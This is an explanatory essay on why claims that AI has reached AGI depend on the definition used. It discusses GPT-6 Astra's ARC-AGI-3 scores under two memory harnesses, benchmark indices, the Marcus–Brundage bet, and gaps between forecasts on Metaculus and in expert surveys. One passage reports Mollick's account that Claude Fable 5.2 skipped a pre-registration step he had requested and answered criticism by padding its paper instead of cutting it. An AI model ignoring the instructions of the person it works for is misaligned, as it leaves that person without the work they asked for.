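ARC Prize, which runs the successors to Chollet's ARC puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A model's score depends on how its efficiency compares with people's, not just on how many games it finishes. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but not every tester did so efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored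 48% on the public games.

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The model carries forward only the notes it selects in the Standard harness, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it, which OpenAI calls compaction.

A person who forgets everything he was thinking after each move in a long game has to rely on a notebook. He may be just as clever as someone playing the same game who remembers her plans between moves, but he will spend much of the game working out again what he already knew.

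ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than without it at the highest. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run without it cost about $26,000.

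OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize defines the adapter as a test condition in which a model uses the memory features that its own provider designed, so another company's model would use that company's features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* misleadingly describes the adapter as software that rival developers can't use.

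ARC Prize reports both scores because they are useful for different comparisons. The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember their plans without writing them down. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. This is demanding, since a person who forgot every thought between moves would probably do badly too.

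People also mixed up the two harnesses when measuring progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread, including through the site's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Live Science also reports that the figure changed from 98.6% in a draft OpenAI gave journalists before the launch to 99.9% on the published page. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, one for maximum effort and one for high effort, so neither is necessarily an error. But choosing the best of six runs raises the headline figure. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained of this kind of practice, which people in the industry call "benchmaxxing".

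With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

The count covers only what Astra did inside the games, not its training, so it measures skill-acquisition efficiency only if that training counts as prior knowledge. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings. Before any model did well, ARC Prize said that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Astra learns this kind of game at least as efficiently as people do, but ARC Prize's definition requires the same for *any* skill a human can acquire.

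### Breadth without a common scale

The AGI Society lists these scores, among others, that OpenAI reported for Astra:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | software and system administration | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | automating business workflows | 41.4% |

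Astra is an AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard because its range is wide. The models of 2023 also met that standard, so meeting it doesn't establish whether Astra is special.

Morris and colleagues' levels could distinguish them, but assigning a level requires percentiles among skilled adults, which these scores don't provide. A score of 41.4% on business workflows might beat most office workers or almost none. The scores also don't show that Astra is worse at workflows than at mathematics, because the tests aren't equally hard.

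Combining benchmark scores into an index introduces another choice, and changing the index can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, no better than Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 led with 53.

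### Paid work

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* finds that Astra comes closer than any earlier OpenAI model to the autonomy the company's charter requires. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took 75 and scored lower.

Whether Astra also outperforms people at most valuable work is much less clear. The Vals Index weights models' results by each sector's share of the American economy, which makes it one of the closer matches to the charter's definition. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports a score of 63.13% for Astra, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.97%. These figures rank the models but don't include a score for human workers.

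Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol had on another test, GDPval-AA v2, which uses tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also cost about 75% more per task than Sol on Artificial Analysis's general tests. The charter doesn't mention cost, but some forecasting questions do, so a more capable model can be further from meeting their criteria if its price is higher.

To apply the charter, testers would need to give Astra and experienced workers the same jobs long enough to include the usual interruptions, unclear instructions and corrections. They would also have to decide whether "most" refers to workers or wages.

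### Memory and the other mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published a score for Astra. If Astra, like GPT-5, can't store new long-term memories, it could score at most 90 out of 100 and would not be an AGI by their definition.

The ARC-AGI-3 results don't settle whether Astra can remember a game the following week, because the adapter lets it keep its reasoning during a game. A tester could teach Astra the rules on Monday, start a new session on Friday without giving it notes, and see what it still knew.

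### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about AI progress at odds of 10 to 1. They chose ten tasks, with criteria taken from Marcus's earlier essays. The tasks include quickly learning almost any new video game, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

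When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks in the bet, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reproduces his comments. Days later, replying to Huang, he said Astra had succeeded at one or two. These are most likely the video games and the proofs. Marcus has a stake in the bet, so a neutral panel would be a better judge.

Forrester's complaint about superintelligence applies to three of the ten tasks, which require a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hardly any person could do these three, but a system that did only the other seven would be one short of the eight required. Passing would be good evidence of general intelligence, but failing would be much weaker evidence against it.

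### Five definitions, one model

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | met for these games, unsettled beyond them | learning open-ended skills outside games |
| Broad skills (Agüera y Arcas; Morris and colleagues) | strong but uneven results in many fields | yes for Agüera y Arcas; no established level for Morris and colleagues | percentiles among skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
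| Most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 63.13% on the Vals Index; 41.4% on AutomationBench | not shown | whole jobs, done by Astra and by workers |
| An educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | no published profile | unknown | all ten domains, especially memory |
| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | one or two, by Marcus's count | no | a neutral panel's judgment of all ten |

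Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales proposed a simpler check. He told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure would count against Astra only under a definition of AGI that requires every human ability.

### Results that belong to other models

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalize and verify it, so only that later work is evidence about Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) credits Astra itself with helping to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

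The distinction matters because a company could fill in every row of the table with a different model. If one model proves theorems, another runs an office and a third learns games, the company may still not have a general system.

In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked whether this model was an AGI and, unlike Brockman and Huang, defined the term. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he required an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this definition leaves out most actual jobs.

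Mollick's answer was "almost". Fable wrote him an original research paper, which estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. He thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered each criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Fable also didn't register its plan in advance, though he had asked it to. Anyone who disagrees with Mollick can make clear whether they dispute his definition or his evidence.

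On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant. Yann LeCun answered that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours.

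One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is again the problem of separating prior knowledge from experience, now with a human learner. LeCun's example also concerns physical skill, which a proof doesn't test.

### One belief can give several dates

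Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that machines will overtake people in another 4 of 100 office occupations each year, starting from none at the beginning of 2026. She should then expect them to lead in 51 occupations by late 2038, in 90 by the middle of 2048 and in all 100 by the end of 2050. Depending on the definition, newspapers could report that she expects AGI in 2038 or in 2050, though she has only one view of how fast AI will improve.

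The gap between "most" and "all" could easily be larger in reality, because the last few occupations may be much harder than the rest.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has two well-known questions about AGI. As of 26 July 2026, before Astra's launch, the forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

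For the weaker standard, a single system must do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on sentences that test whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- beat three-quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

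The stronger standard requires a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a detailed model car. The model car probably explains much of the four-year gap, because assembling it requires a dexterous robot. That requirement is irrelevant to someone who wants to know when AI will draft contracts.

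Even for the weaker question, a system might be able to pass all four tests years before anyone arranges them, so forecasters also have to predict what testers will do.

### What a conditional date means

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its definition requires an AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Mollick's standard only requires a system to be better than most experts at most computer tasks, so a system could comfortably meet it and still fail the institute's.

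The institute's experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date for it was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047.

For someone who holds both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so it would be wrong to report that the experts think AGI is as likely as not by then. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which must be some time after 2050.

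### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts in 2023 and found a strange gap between two forecasts. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

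The second date is 69 years later than the first, although the two should be close, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, including talking to the family and deciding when not to operate, it is hard to see what part of the job remains.

Most of the gap is probably a framing effect. The occupation group first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Different beliefs don't explain it either, because Grace and colleagues assigned researchers to the two questions at random. They didn't claim to know the cause, and another possible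 one is that some researchers think a job is more than its tasks.

The year before, researchers had answered the same two questions with 2060 and 2164. The wording hadn't changed, so the shift to earlier dates probably reflects new beliefs about AI, though some of the respondents were different.

Comparing pairs of forecasts in this way helps to separate the causes:

| Comparison | Dates | Most likely cause of the gap |
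|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weaker and stronger tests | 2028 and 2032 | definition |
| AI Impacts, 2023: tasks and occupations | 2047 and 2116 | framing |
| AI Impacts, tasks: surveys of 2022 and 2023 | 2060 and 2047 | beliefs about progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts and superforecasters | 2050 and 2047 | beliefs about progress |
| Metaculus's stronger test and the institute's experts | 2032 and 2050 | impossible to tell |

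People usually argue about comparisons like the last one. The forecasters, the definitions and the form of the question all differ, and only one of the two dates is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The 18-year gap could shrink to very little if both groups answered the same question.

A harder definition doesn't always come with a later forecast. The 2023 survey's "every task" includes physical work, which the institute's definition leaves out, yet its forecast date is three years earlier. The harder definition can't explain the earlier date, so the cause must be the people forecasting, the wording or the condition about 2100.

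### Writing a forecast that someone can check

A forecast discussed in a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027. It treats the spread of AI through the economy separately. In its central scenario, which has a 50% probability, AI does half of all knowledge jobs less than ten years after AGI appears.

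One commenter thought that anyone who believed this should also bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But that bet combines two uncertain claims. If the central scenario is the only one in which AI spreads that fast, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and takes over half of knowledge jobs within ten years is 25% × 50%, or 12.5%. Even then, most of the job losses might come near the end of the ten years.

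The 90% forecast still leaves a tester with decisions to make. A more complete version, with an invented probability, might go like this:

> There is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, one AI model will do a month's work in at least 45 of 50 office jobs, picked at random from a government list, better and more cheaply than the median employee. The model may use its provider's own software but no human help. Supervisors will judge the work without knowing whether the model or an employee did it.

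"One AI model" rules out combining the achievements of several models, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. The sentence about software settles in advance the kind of argument that followed Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. "At least 45 of 50" replaces "most", and "the median employee" specifies which humans the machine has to beat, as Johnson asked.

The forecast also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test. The forecaster could cancel the prediction or let a named panel estimate the result from other evidence. She should decide before 2030, because by then the people who bet will know which rule favours them.
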